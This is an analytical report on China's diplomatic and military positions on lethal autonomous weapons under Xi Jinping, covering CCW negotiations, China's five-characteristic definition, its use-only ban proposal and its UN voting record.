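# China's Positions on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Military AI under Xi Jinping

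## Background: autonomous weapons, the forums that discuss them and who speaks for China

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated by a person, select and attack targets without further human action. States have discussed them at the United Nations since 2014, and China has said there since 2016 that it supports a treaty. In 2018 it called for a ban on using them that would leave states free to develop and produce them. At home, the Communist Party has told its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), to speed up the military use of artificial intelligence. Chinese diplomats and military leaders address different audiences, and their statements do not all carry the same authority.

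### What makes a weapon autonomous

With a remote-controlled weapon, a person at a distance decides whether to attack. The crew of an American MQ-9 Reaper drone watches a video feed, picks the target and fires the missile. An automatic weapon needs nobody at the moment of attack, but it reacts only to a single fixed trigger. An anti-personnel mine, for example, explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it. An autonomous weapon searches for and selects its target itself. The Israeli Harpy, a small drone with a warhead, circles over an area, detects the emissions of air-defence radars and dives into one that matches the types in its memory. The people who launch it set the area and the kind of target but do not know in advance which radar it will hit or when.

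Real weapons do not fit neatly into these classes. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) describes autonomy as a spectrum and notes that different functions of one weapon can have different degrees of it. For example, a drone may fly itself to a target that a person has chosen. The report also records that some delegations thought a working definition of LAWS was essential, while others thought talks could advance without one. States have still not agreed on a definition. A ban would cover only the weapons that fit its definition, so a narrower definition would let a state accept the ban while giving up less.

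It is also uncertain how widely such weapons are already used. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) cites growing reports of them on the battlefield. The account in an Associated Press dispatch, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), is more cautious. It reports that activists point to some instances of armed drones that can strike independently, but that there has been no widespread rollout.

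International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already governs all weapons. It requires those who plan or carry out an attack to distinguish civilians from combatants, to refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain, and to take precautions. The states in the 2018 expert group agreed that this law applies fully to LAWS and that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". They also agreed that a state developing or acquiring a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use.

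The group did not agree on whether existing law is enough. Some held that no further legal measures were needed. Others wanted a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations, a political declaration on human control, or more work on practical matters such as legal reviews of new weapons. Those calling for new law question who makes the legal judgements in an attack. Someone has to decide whether a particular truck carries soldiers and whether the strike would cause excessive harm to people nearby. If the operator does not know which truck the weapon will hit, it is hard to say that the operator has decided either question.

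### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

Most of the debate takes place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty with 128 parties, including China. Its main text sets out scope and procedure, and five separate protocols contain the rules on particular weapons, including a ban on blinding laser weapons. A binding agreement on LAWS would be a sixth protocol and would bind only the states that accepted it.

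The CCW began to discuss autonomous weapons in 2014. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has led the work since 2017, according to Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*. The group is open to every party, and delegations speak for their governments rather than as independent experts. Outside organisations also attend and speak. The group's first mandate was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations", so it could propose a treaty but not conclude one. In 2026 it met for two five-day sessions, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The second ended early on 5 September, closing three years of work with a final report that Human Rights Watch calls significantly watered down.

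The recommendations then go to a meeting of the parties or, about every five years, to a review conference. At the review conference, Main Committee II considers both LAWS and proposals for additional protocols, according to the chair's remarks in a United Nations transcript.

The parties decide by consensus at each of these stages. In the CCW, this means a decision passes only if no state objects, so "any single country can thwart an agreement", as the Associated Press put it. The rule applies to procedure as well as substance. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4* describes a 2023 meeting at which Russia rejected every proposal the Argentine chair made in a full day of debate. The whole meeting had to proceed informally, and delegations discussed the GGE's next mandate behind closed doors.

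The review conference of November 2026 shows how the rule weakens a text. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the wording through the last two days. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty, but the account agrees with the Associated Press on the result.

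A clear majority had backed a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the operative parts of the draft were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft called for negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", without specifying whether it would be legally binding. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both phrases had been removed. The conference decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

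The rule also makes it hard to judge how serious a state's support for a treaty is. A government can call for binding rules in the CCW with little risk of being bound by them if it expects another government to block them. If that happens, nobody learns whether the others would have accepted the stronger text. The same problem arises with every military power in the CCW that has spoken in favour of a treaty, including China.

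### The First Committee and the REAIM summits

The First Committee of the UN General Assembly handles disarmament and international security. All UN members sit on it, and it decides by majority, so no single state can block a text. When a resolution is contested, each government has to vote yes or no, abstain or stay away. But General Assembly resolutions do not oblige states to disarm or to give up a weapon.

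The Assembly can, however, start its own process. Its resolution 79/62 led to consultations on LAWS outside the CCW, at which the Dutch chair of the GGE reported on the Geneva talks (in den Bosch, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). The Assembly can also adopt a treaty by vote. In 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. This route would let states that want a ban on autonomous weapons avoid a veto, but the countries that build the most advanced weapons might not join the resulting treaty.

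The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are held outside the UN's treaty process. The summits in 2023, 2024 and 2026 each produced a non-binding text. No state can veto the text, and governments do not vote on it but decide individually whether to endorse it. China endorsed the first text and declined to endorse the other two. Because endorsement is not legally binding, a refusal reflects a government's view of the wording, the hosts or the forum, but does not release it from any obligation.

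### Who speaks for China

The Foreign Ministry speaks for China in the UN forums, and its Department of Arms Control leads on the subject. The department's director-general, Sun Xiaobo, set out the current line to the First Committee on 8 October 2026. China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026) reports that Sun named four principles for military AI: human control, responsible use, differentiated regulation and inclusive consultation. Sun said that "relevant weapons systems must remain under human control" and that countries should not use AI to seek "absolute military superiority". China's ambassador for disarmament affairs usually speaks for the country in Geneva, leads its delegation in the CCW and presents its working papers. These diplomats state government policy but do not command soldiers or decide what the PLA buys.

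The Defence Ministry's spokespeople speak publicly for the military, and the ministry deals with foreign armed forces and the press, but the Central Military Commission commands the PLA. On 30 November 2023 a reporter asked the spokesperson Wu Qian about a possible agreement with the United States to limit the unsupervised military use of AI. Geopolitechs' *China's National Defense Ministry pledges to regulate military use of AI* gives his answer in Chinese and English. Wu called on major countries in particular to be prudent, opposed using an advantage in AI to harm other countries' sovereignty, and said China would work with others to keep the weapons in question under human control. The English version has "absolute human control", but the Chinese word is *yongyuan*, which means "always". Neither version explains what a person would have to do for a weapon to count as under human control.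 Geopolitechs sees "strategic ambiguity" in China's approach generally, and suggests that it serves to win legitimacy for China's own autonomous weapons and to set limits on more advanced American ones.

Xi Jinping stands above both ministries. He is general secretary of the Communist Party, president of the state and chairman of the Central Military Commission (gov.cn, 2026). The presidency matters least for the armed forces, because the PLA answers to the party, and party doctrine gives the commission's chairman ultimate responsibility for it. An instruction from Xi on what the PLA should develop is therefore an order to the people who can carry it out, unlike a speech by an arms control official in New York.

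### What Xi has said

Xi's instructions on military AI are part of a longer modernization effort. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024) explains that Chinese doctrine divides this effort into three overlapping phases. Mechanization supplies the vehicles, ships and aircraft. Informatization connects them through networks and makes precision strikes possible. Intelligentization adds AI and related technologies, and the PLA uses "intelligentized warfare" to mean fighting in which AI is used throughout weapons, command and support. Official English translations obscure the term by rendering the same Chinese word sometimes as "intelligent" and sometimes as "smart".

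In his report to the party's 19th congress on 18 October 2017, Xi told the armed forces to "speed up development of intelligent military", according to the translation reproduced by the USC US-China Institute. The order was part of a timetable to largely complete military modernization by 2035 and build world-class forces by mid-century.

Xi was more specific five years later, in a speech on 16 October 2022 that the Chinese Communist Party published in English as the *20th Party Congress Report* (2023). He called on the PLA to study "informatized and intelligent warfare" and to "speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities". The government's 2019 defence white paper had said only that intelligentized warfare was on the horizon. The Strategist's *Xi's CCP congress speech indicates a major push towards military intelligentisation* drew this contrast within days of the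 speech.

Xi gave his most recent instruction on 30 July 2026, at a study session of the Politburo, the party's leading body. According to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), he called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and the gradual creation of "an intelligent military system". He also repeated that the party must keep absolute leadership over the armed forces. The article is the state news agency's summary, not a transcript, so the exact wording is Xinhua's.

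These statements set a direction and a pace, but an "unmanned" and "intelligent" weapon is not necessarily "autonomous" in the sense used at the Geneva talks. A drone whose software finds targets would satisfy Xi's instruction whether or not a human operator had to approve the attack. Bresnick notes that the PLA has released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare and that the definitions remain purposefully vague. None of the three statements mentions LAWS, a ban or a limit on what the PLA may build.

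Xi's contribution to the diplomatic side is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which he announced on 18 October 2023 in a speech to the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2023), in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*). The government then published the text and sent it to the United Nations with a covering note from its ambassador in New York (Zhang (2023), in *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*).

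China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) deals almost entirely with civilian AI. Its one sentence on military AI says that all countries, "especially major countries", should take "a prudent and responsible attitude" to the research, development and application of AI in the military field. The sentence covers development as well as use, and in this respect is broader than the ban China had called for in 2018. But it recommends only an attitude and names no weapon that a state would have to give up. Another passage says that AI should always remain "under human control", but it is addressed to research and development bodies in general and appears among recommendations on testing and data quality, so it is not a rule about weapons. Wu applied the phrase to weapons systems six weeks later, in the same answer that cited Xi's initiative.

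The orders to speed up intelligentization are thus Xi's own, although a congress report is also a collective party document, which the general secretary delivers on behalf of the Central Committee. State plans repeat them. According to Janes, the five-year plan that the legislature adopted in March 2026 gives priority to the shift to "intelligentised" warfare. The Global AI Governance Initiative carries Xi's authority because he launched it, but its wording is the government's. The government, through its diplomats and spokespeople, has supported a treaty on LAWS, called for a ban on their use and demanded that weapons stay under human control. Xi came nearest to these positions in November 2024, when he and US President Joe Biden stated that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

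## The call for a ban on use, and China's conditions for a treaty

### The 2016 paper

China asked for new law on LAWS on 12 December 2016, at the CCW's fifth review conference. *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016) accepts that the law of armed conflict governs these weapons "in principle", but describes serious problems in applying it. China doubted that such a weapon could tell soldiers from civilians, said outright that it could not make proportionate decisions about civilian harm, and expected difficulty in holding anyone accountable for its use.

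Governments that see no need for a treaty often point to national legal reviews of new weapons. China called these reviews useful but insufficient, because each state conducts them in its own way and the results have no binding legal force. It therefore backed a new binding protocol on the use of LAWS, which it compared to the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers.

The delegation also saw military value in LAWS, which it described as especially suited to dangerous missions involving nuclear, biological or chemical threats. It warned that their "development and use" would make wars cheaper and more frequent, yet it asked for rules only on use. Such rules would address this danger only if states that had the weapons refrained from using them even in a war they might be losing. The delegation called on states to be cautious until there was a solution and, above all, to prevent indiscriminate use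 against civilians, which existing law already forbids.

### April 2018: a position paper, a statement and a reply

China submitted a new position paper when the Group of Governmental Experts met in Geneva from 9 to 13 April 2018. Kania (2018), a specialist on the Chinese military at the Center for a New American Security, compared it with the 2016 paper in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. She found that the new paper no longer expressed support for a protocol. China now asked only for "full consideration of the applicability of general legal norms". It also described LAWS very narrowly, as weapons that have all five of the characteristics it listed.

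A few days later, on 13 April, the delegation announced its "desire to negotiate and conclude" a protocol "to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, asked the delegation what the ban would cover. The campaign's *Report on Activities* (Wareham 2018) records the delegation's reply that China supported a ban on use but not on development or production. In a statement to the meeting on 13 April, published by Human Rights Watch, the campaign also said China had confirmed that the ban it supported would cover only use.

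The evidence that China excluded development and production thus comes from the campaigners' account of an exchange, which is weaker than a Chinese document. But they had little reason to invent the reply, because it made China a less valuable addition to their list of countries calling for a ban. They had just expanded that list from 22 to 26 by adding China, Austria, Colombia and Djibouti, and they marked China's name with an asterisk in the published version.

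It is less clear whether China changed its mind that week. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists China among the speakers on the characteristics of LAWS on 9 April, human-machine interaction on 11 April and policy options on 13 April, so the delegation may have saved its proposal for the debate on options. Kania instead sees some deliberate ambiguity, which lets China keep its choices open. Wareham reports that China expressed its wish for a protocol "for the first time", but China had already supported one in 2016. The new elements were the word "ban" and the stated wish to negotiate.

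The statement made China the only permanent member of the Security Council in favour of negotiating new law. France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all rejected any move to do so at that meeting. On the day of the statement, Kania notes, the Chinese air force released details of a coming contest to evaluate fully autonomous drone swarms. A ban on use alone would have allowed the contest to go ahead.

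### What a ban on use leaves out

Under a use-only ban, a state could design an autonomous weapon, test it, buy thousands and train its troops to launch them. It would break the treaty only by using them. Other governments would see the stockpile and have a reason to build their own, in case the state broke the ban early in a war.

A ban on use is also hard to verify. If a drone destroys a truck, investigators may be able to identify the drone from the wreckage, but they may not be able to tell whether an operator approved the target or the software chose it. The attacking army holds the records that would show which happened. The same model of drone may also be able to work either way, with a software change removing the need for approval.

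The use-only approach predates China's proposal. The CCW's full title refers to "Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons", and the blinding-laser protocol of 1995 follows this pattern. Its first article forbids states to use laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye or to an eye with corrective lenses, or to transfer such weapons to anyone. The protocol does not ban their development, production or stockpiling.

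China can therefore cite a precedent for leaving development out, but its own proposal appears to be narrower than that precedent. The reported wording of April 2018 covers only use, so unlike the precedent it would let states go on selling LAWS to one another. A ban on use also takes away most of the reason to build a laser designed to blind people, but it would leave good reasons to build an autonomous drone, because troops could still fly the drone with an operator approving each attack.

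The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, to which China is a party, goes much further. Its members must never develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. They must also destroy any they have and admit international inspectors. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited only use. Major powers kept large stocks of gas for decades under that protocol, and Iraq, a party to it, used gas against Iran in the 1980s.

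Chemical weapons are easier to inspect than LAWS. An inspector can count shells and take samples at a factory, whereas a state can quickly copy, hide or alter targeting software. A ban on developing LAWS would therefore be as hard to verify as a ban on using them, so verification alone is not a reason to prefer either. The better argument for banning development as well is that governments would have to stop their programmes in peacetime, when other states can still protest and troops do not yet have the weapons.

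The campaigners recorded no reason for China's exclusion of development. The closest to an explanation is a passage in the April 2018 paper, quoted by Kania, that opposes any "prejudged outcome which may impede the development of AI technology". The concern has some basis, since software that recognises vehicles for a delivery robot can also help a weapon find them. To address it, the campaign passed on a suggestion from its engineers and scientists, in a statement published by Human Rights Watch, to define the weapons by the functions of selecting and engaging targets so that civilian uses are not disrupted. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly prohibits toxic chemicals according to their purpose, so industry can go on using many of the same substances.

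### Kania's reading of China's motives

Kania suggests that China may gain from calling for a ban even if no ban follows. Under the PLA's concept of "legal warfare", law is a means of restricting an opponent and denying it legitimacy. A public call for a ban could pressure the United States and other democracies, whose armed forces are more sensitive to public opinion. A ban covering only weapons with all five characteristics would restrict China little, and it might make other autonomous weapons seem legitimate. Kania also points to China's record on cyber issues, where Beijing denounced American "hegemonism" while developing its own offensive capabilities.

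But Kania also gives reasons why China might tolerate a ban. The PLA's command culture favours central control, and its leaders hesitate to give even their own officers much autonomy, so they are unlikely to deploy weapons they cannot reliably control. China has also accepted arms control treaties that limited its own forces, and its 2017 plan for AI called for deeper international cooperation on laws and regulations.

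These points are as consistent with a sincere interest in a narrow treaty as with a propaganda effort. Kania wrote four days after the statement and inferred China's motives from doctrine and past conduct, not from any account of how Beijing made the decision. China's later behaviour is a better test, especially its conditions for a treaty and its votes at the United Nations.

### Definition first, in the CCW, when conditions are ripe

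China's oldest condition is agreement on what the treaty would cover. In the 2016 paper, the delegation called definition and scope "the precondition and basis" for discussing anything else. It wanted states to settle how to measure autonomy, how autonomous weapons differ from automatic and remote-controlled ones, and what role people must play. It rejected "meaningful human control", the campaigners' central term, as too vague to replace a strict definition. It also wanted to separate offensive from defensive uses and lethal from non-lethal ones. Each of these distinctions could create an exemption. For example, a treaty that covered only offensive weapons might not apply to a ship's gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles.

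There is a reasonable case for agreeing on a definition first, because a government cannot judge what it would give up until it knows which weapons a ban would cover. Wareham argued in 2018 for starting negotiations first, holding that states could best resolve their differences over human control during the talks. The order matters because the CCW works by consensus. If a definition must come first, any state, including China, can hold up a treaty by refusing to agree on one.

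China also attaches a condition about timing. In a statement that apparently dates from October 2025, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs supported negotiating a legally binding instrument "when the conditions are mature" ("when conditions are ripe" in other English versions of the formula). The phrase sets no test or date, so other governments cannot show that they have met the condition. It is also more reserved than China's reported statement of April 2018 that it wished to negotiate and conclude a protocol.

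The ministry also called the CCW the most appropriate forum. China repeated this in its *Working paper* (2025), submitted to that year's meeting of the CCW's parties and dated 27 November. It wanted the expert group to continue its discussions under the existing mandate and make "substantive progress as soon as possible". The paper contains no call for a ban or a treaty on LAWS. This omission does not prove that China had changed its policy, because much of the paper deals with landmine clearance and the convention in general, and the ministry had recently repeated its conditional support for a binding instrument. But 42 other states had gone further in September by declaring that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft text, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

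China's condition on a definition came closer to being met in 2026. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report in The Express Tribune, says the text that the 128 parties accepted in September defines LAWS. As a party, China could have blocked it. But the text is not binding, and governments can reopen the question of definition when they draft an instrument. China can still say that there is no agreed legal definition, but it is harder to argue that states lack a basis for negotiations.

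### China's votes at the General Assembly

Since 2023 the First Committee has voted every autumn on a resolution about autonomous weapons. The full General Assembly then votes on it, usually in December.

| Vote | In favour | Against | Abstaining | China |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| First Committee, 1 November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Abstained |
| General Assembly, 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Abstained |
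| First Committee, 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | – |
| General Assembly, 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | – |
| First Committee, 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Abstained |
| General Assembly, 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Abstained |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | – | – | – |

A dash in the last column means that the totals do not show how China voted. The 2023 figures come from Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) and Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). Both 2024 figures come from Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, and the October 2026 figure comes from Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

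Austria and its co-sponsors made modest requests in the resolutions they put forward from 2023 to 2025. In 2023 the Assembly requested a report from the Secretary-General. In 2024 it arranged two days of consultations in New York, which Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) called a small step towards a treaty. The Assembly did not call for immediate negotiations in any of the three years, so a state could vote in favour without committing itself to a treaty.

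China's preference for the CCW does not explain the 2025 abstentions well, though it might explain an abstention on a resolution that set up talks elsewhere. The 2025 resolution did not provide for more consultations in New York. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records that it called on the CCW's own parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". China may have thought this wording pointed to negotiations too soon. It may also have disliked a passage that encouraged "further exchanges" without naming a forum.

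China abstained when the Assembly voted on the resolution in December 2025, as did Argentina, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea, Belarus and Burundi voted against it. Russia had been more hostile than China from the start. In 2023 its delegate told the First Committee that Russia would vote against four of the draft's paragraphs separately and against the draft as a whole, according to the United Nations record. By abstaining, China avoided both opposing a treaty process and joining the large majority that wanted to speed it up.

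### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, the year UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set as the deadline for negotiations. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the United States was expected to oppose talks on a binding treaty. The campaign counted 130 countries in favour of such a treaty. Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said only about a dozen opposed it, including the United States, Israel and Russia.

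Van Rooijen did not name China among the opponents, and China was not one of the seven countries that proposed opening negotiations (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama). Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, blames Russia for the failure to open formal negotiations. The Associated Press report carried by ABC News includes activists' criticism of Russia and the United States but does not mention China. China's absence from the criticism fits its stated policy of accepting a binding treaty in principle, but does not show that it pressed for a stronger result. The United States opposes a binding treaty, and Russia objected even to the word "negotiate". Once Russia had objected, China could keep its support for a treaty on record without deciding whether conditions were ripe.

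The mandate to "elaborate" an instrument runs until 2028, with two sessions in 2027. It keeps the work in the CCW, as China wanted, and lets any party, including China, block the result. But NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) explains that the rules countries propose over these two years could be binding or optional. An optional text would fall short of the binding protocol China asked for in 2016.

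## What China counts as a weapon to be banned

In its April 2018 position paper, China first listed the five characteristics it says a weapon must have to be banned. It repeated the list almost word for word in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which appears to be its most detailed text on the question. The working paper it submitted in November 2025 does not mention them, and UNODA lists no Chinese paper among those the expert group received in 2026.

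### The five characteristics

Kania reproduces the list from the 2018 paper. A weapon to be banned has:

- lethality, meaning a large enough charge, or other means, to kill;
- full autonomy, meaning that people neither intervene nor have control "during the entire process of executing a task";
- no means of termination, so that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started;
- indiscriminate killing, meaning that it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets";
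- self-evolution, meaning that it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

China's definition is narrow because a weapon must have all five characteristics to meet it. A weapon that needs an operator to approve the target does not qualify because it is not fully autonomous, and neither does one with a working abort command, because someone can terminate it.

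Of the five characteristics, self-evolution excludes the most weapons. An ordinary anti-personnel mine nearly has the other four, since it kills without an operator, explodes under anyone who steps on it and often cannot be switched off, but it does not learn. Many modern weapons do not learn in the sense China describes either. Engineers usually train the target-recognition software before the weapon leaves the factory, and it does not change in flight. The software may make errors that surprise the engineers, such as mistaking a bus for a tank, without having learned anything new.

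The boundary is also unclear because China has not said whose expectations the weapon must exceed, or by how much. One reader of *China's position on autonomous weapons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks how the test would apply to software that keeps an external memory or adapts from a few examples.

Other states were considering some of the same ideas. According to the United Nations summary of the April 2018 debate, delegations discussed self-learning machines that might redefine their own targets and whether the lack of a "stop button" should be a characteristic of LAWS.

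### Unacceptable and acceptable weapons

In 2018 China used the five characteristics to describe LAWS as a whole. In its August 2022 paper, it used them to describe a smaller class, "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and left the definition of LAWS open for further discussion. It proposed that states prohibit these weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones.

China bases its argument for the division on what it calls the killing chain, the steps of observation, orientation, decision and action that lead to an attack. It argues that a weapon can be autonomous at one step without being indiscriminate. A reconnaissance drone, for example, may be highly autonomous yet play no part in the killing. China therefore warned that a general ban could weaken countries' legitimate defence and even their right to use the technology peacefully.

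China suggested a legal instrument for unacceptable weapons, modelled on the blinding-laser protocol. It did not repeat the position campaigners had recorded in 2018, that a ban should cover only the use of such weapons. But the blinding-laser protocol does not ban development, so the suggestion is weak evidence that China now wanted to stop states from building them. Elsewhere in the paper, China asked countries only for "self-restraint" in research and development.

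China wrote that the characteristics of an unacceptable weapon "should include but not limited to" the five. This wording could make the class of unacceptable weapons smaller or larger. If a weapon must have every characteristic on the list, adding a sixth would exempt more weapons. But China may have meant that a weapon could also be unacceptable for other reasons. China more likely meant the smaller class, because it proposed the legal instrument for weapons "with all of the five characteristics", though it never wrote that a weapon with only four is acceptable.

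China also asked for "more specific evaluation criteria on autonomy and evolution". Both qualities are hard to test. An inspector can try an abort command, but would struggle to measure how far a machine's learning has exceeded what people expected.

For China, an acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous but is "always under human control". People can suspend it at any time, and it complies with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution. China supported "tiered and categorized regulation" of these weapons and training for the people who develop and use them, but it wanted each country to decide on its own measures and how to carry them out. In 2016 China had objected to relying on national legal reviews, and the same objection applies to these national measures.

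### Three invented weapons

Three hypothetical weapons show how the scheme works. A recallable munition circles over a battlefield and picks its own targets, but its crew can call it back, and its software does not change in flight. A vehicle-hunting drone attacks only the types of vehicle on a fixed list. Its software does not change in flight either, but nobody can recall it after launch. A runaway weapon has all five characteristics.

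| Characteristic | Recallable munition | Vehicle-hunting drone | Runaway weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full autonomy | Doubtful | Probably | Yes |
| No means of termination | No | Yes | Yes |
| Indiscriminate killing | No | No | Yes |
| Self-evolution | No | No | Yes |
| China's class | Acceptable, on conditions | Neither | Unacceptable |

The recallable munition is acceptable if the crew's power to call it back amounts to human control and the munition can tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. The crew must also be able to suspend it "at any time", so it stops meeting that condition if an enemy jams the radio link in mid-flight.

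The vehicle-hunting drone falls outside the unacceptable class because it does not learn and its list limits what it attacks, and outside the acceptable class because nobody can suspend it. Existing law still governs its use, but it is unclear whether China would want states to prohibit or regulate it. The same problem arises with a weapon that kills indiscriminately but has an abort command.

States could close this gap in two ways. They could treat every weapon that lacks any of the five characteristics as acceptable, but then the conditions for acceptable weapons would no longer determine which weapons are acceptable. Or they could prohibit every weapon that fails those conditions, including any autonomous weapon that its crew cannot stop. This ban would be far wider than one covering only weapons with all five characteristics.

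The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would restrict autonomous weapons according to their targets. For the expert group's final session in August and September 2026, the ICRC (2026) recommended prohibiting those "designed or used to target humans directly" and limiting the use of others to "military objectives by nature". This category includes tanks, but not a civilian lorry that becomes a military objective only because someone uses it for a military purpose.

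The Red Cross rules would allow the vehicle-hunting drone if its list contained only tanks and similar vehicles, but not if it included ordinary lorries. They would allow the recallable munition to attack radars but not to hunt soldiers, even with its crew watching. China's scheme would accept the munition in both roles if it met the conditions. The runaway weapon would break the Red Cross rules as well, because it attacks people along with everything else. China had asked the expert group in 2022 to distinguish anti-personnel from anti-equipment weapons, but did not use that distinction in either of its classes.

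### The expert group's wider description

The expert group, meanwhile, was working on a much broader description of LAWS. Its December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covered any weapon that could "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The weapon did not have to be unstoppable, indiscriminate or able to learn.

China tried to narrow this text in March 2026, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). It agreed that identifying targets should be one of the core functions, but it objected to a sentence saying that a weapon still fit the description even if an operator had set the parameters of its targets. China asked whether setting those parameters counted as human intervention, and argued that if it did, the weapon should not be classed as LAWS. It wanted to discuss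 the sentence further or delete it. It also wanted to exclude long-standing conventional weapons.

Other delegations also sought a narrower text. Russia proposed replacing "target" with "manpower", and Israel preferred to delete the sentence on parameters. The United States, by contrast, counted loitering munitions and existing air defences as LAWS, noting that states had used such systems for decades without legal controversy. A government that opposes new prohibitions risks little by accepting a broad description, which also supports its argument that many autonomous weapons are lawful.

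In September the chair, Robert in den Bosch, put on record how the group understood the final wording. According to the United Nations transcript, the test was what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A weapon would still count if people had set a class of targets and the weapon chose objects within it. On this reading, all three invented weapons are LAWS.

The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that China then joined the consensus on the report and welcomed its adoption. This does not mean that China accepted a wider ban, since a weapon could fit the report's description without being prohibited, as Ireland's delegate had pointed out in March. In October 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had asked for agreement on both "working characterisations" and the scope of regulation before negotiations. The report supplies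 a characterisation, but China can still argue that a prohibition should apply only to weapons with all five characteristics.

### Would the ban restrain anyone?

The main objection to China's definition is that a ban based on it would cover only weapons that states do not want and may not legally use. An army has little use for a weapon with all five characteristics, because it might attack the troops who launched it and they could not call it off. Using it would already be illegal, because the law of armed conflict forbids indiscriminate attacks.

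This is the basis of Kania's warning that the ban might legitimise other autonomous weapons. Gerald Mako, a researcher at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, examines the legal implications in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). According to Mako, China kept the requirement for all five characteristics through the expert group's 2025 sessions. A weapon that lacks one of them may still fail to recognise civilians or judge proportionality on a crowded battlefield. Sharing decisions between people and software also makes it harder to establish who is responsible for an unlawful attack. Mako notes that China, like other major powers, reveals little about its legal reviews of new weapons.

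Academic studies agree that the definition is narrow, though they are not all independent of Kania. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, which compares twelve definitions by states and international organisations, repeats the description "extremely narrow" from an earlier work that cites her. It also criticises the United Kingdom for setting a high bar, because the British definition covers only systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction".

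In a passage quoted in the LessWrong post, *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (Qiao-Franco and Bode, 2023) finds that the definition "sets an extremely high threshold", but the Chinese delegates interviewed for the paper did not consider it narrow. They thought that rapid progress could soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in advanced countries such as the United States.

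The delegates' fear of unsupervised weapons is a reason for a wider ban than the one China proposed. China's ban would cover only weapons with all five characteristics, so it would not cover an American drone with no human oversight if the drone could distinguish targets or did not learn.

A second reply is that the PLA has its own reasons to want controllable weapons. Kania points to its centralised command culture and its duty to protect the Communist Party's rule. She mentions a Chinese chatbot whose operators took it offline after it answered "No" when asked whether it loved the party. Leaders with such concerns might sincerely want other countries to renounce weapons that could run out of control. But the ban would restrain the PLA less if the PLA was already unlikely to deploy such weapons.

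Supporters can also point out that a specific prohibition is easier to invoke than a general rule, and that states can widen it later. The CCW's parties strengthened their 1980 protocol on landmines in 1996. China's phrase "not limited to" leaves room for a similar change, but any party could block it.

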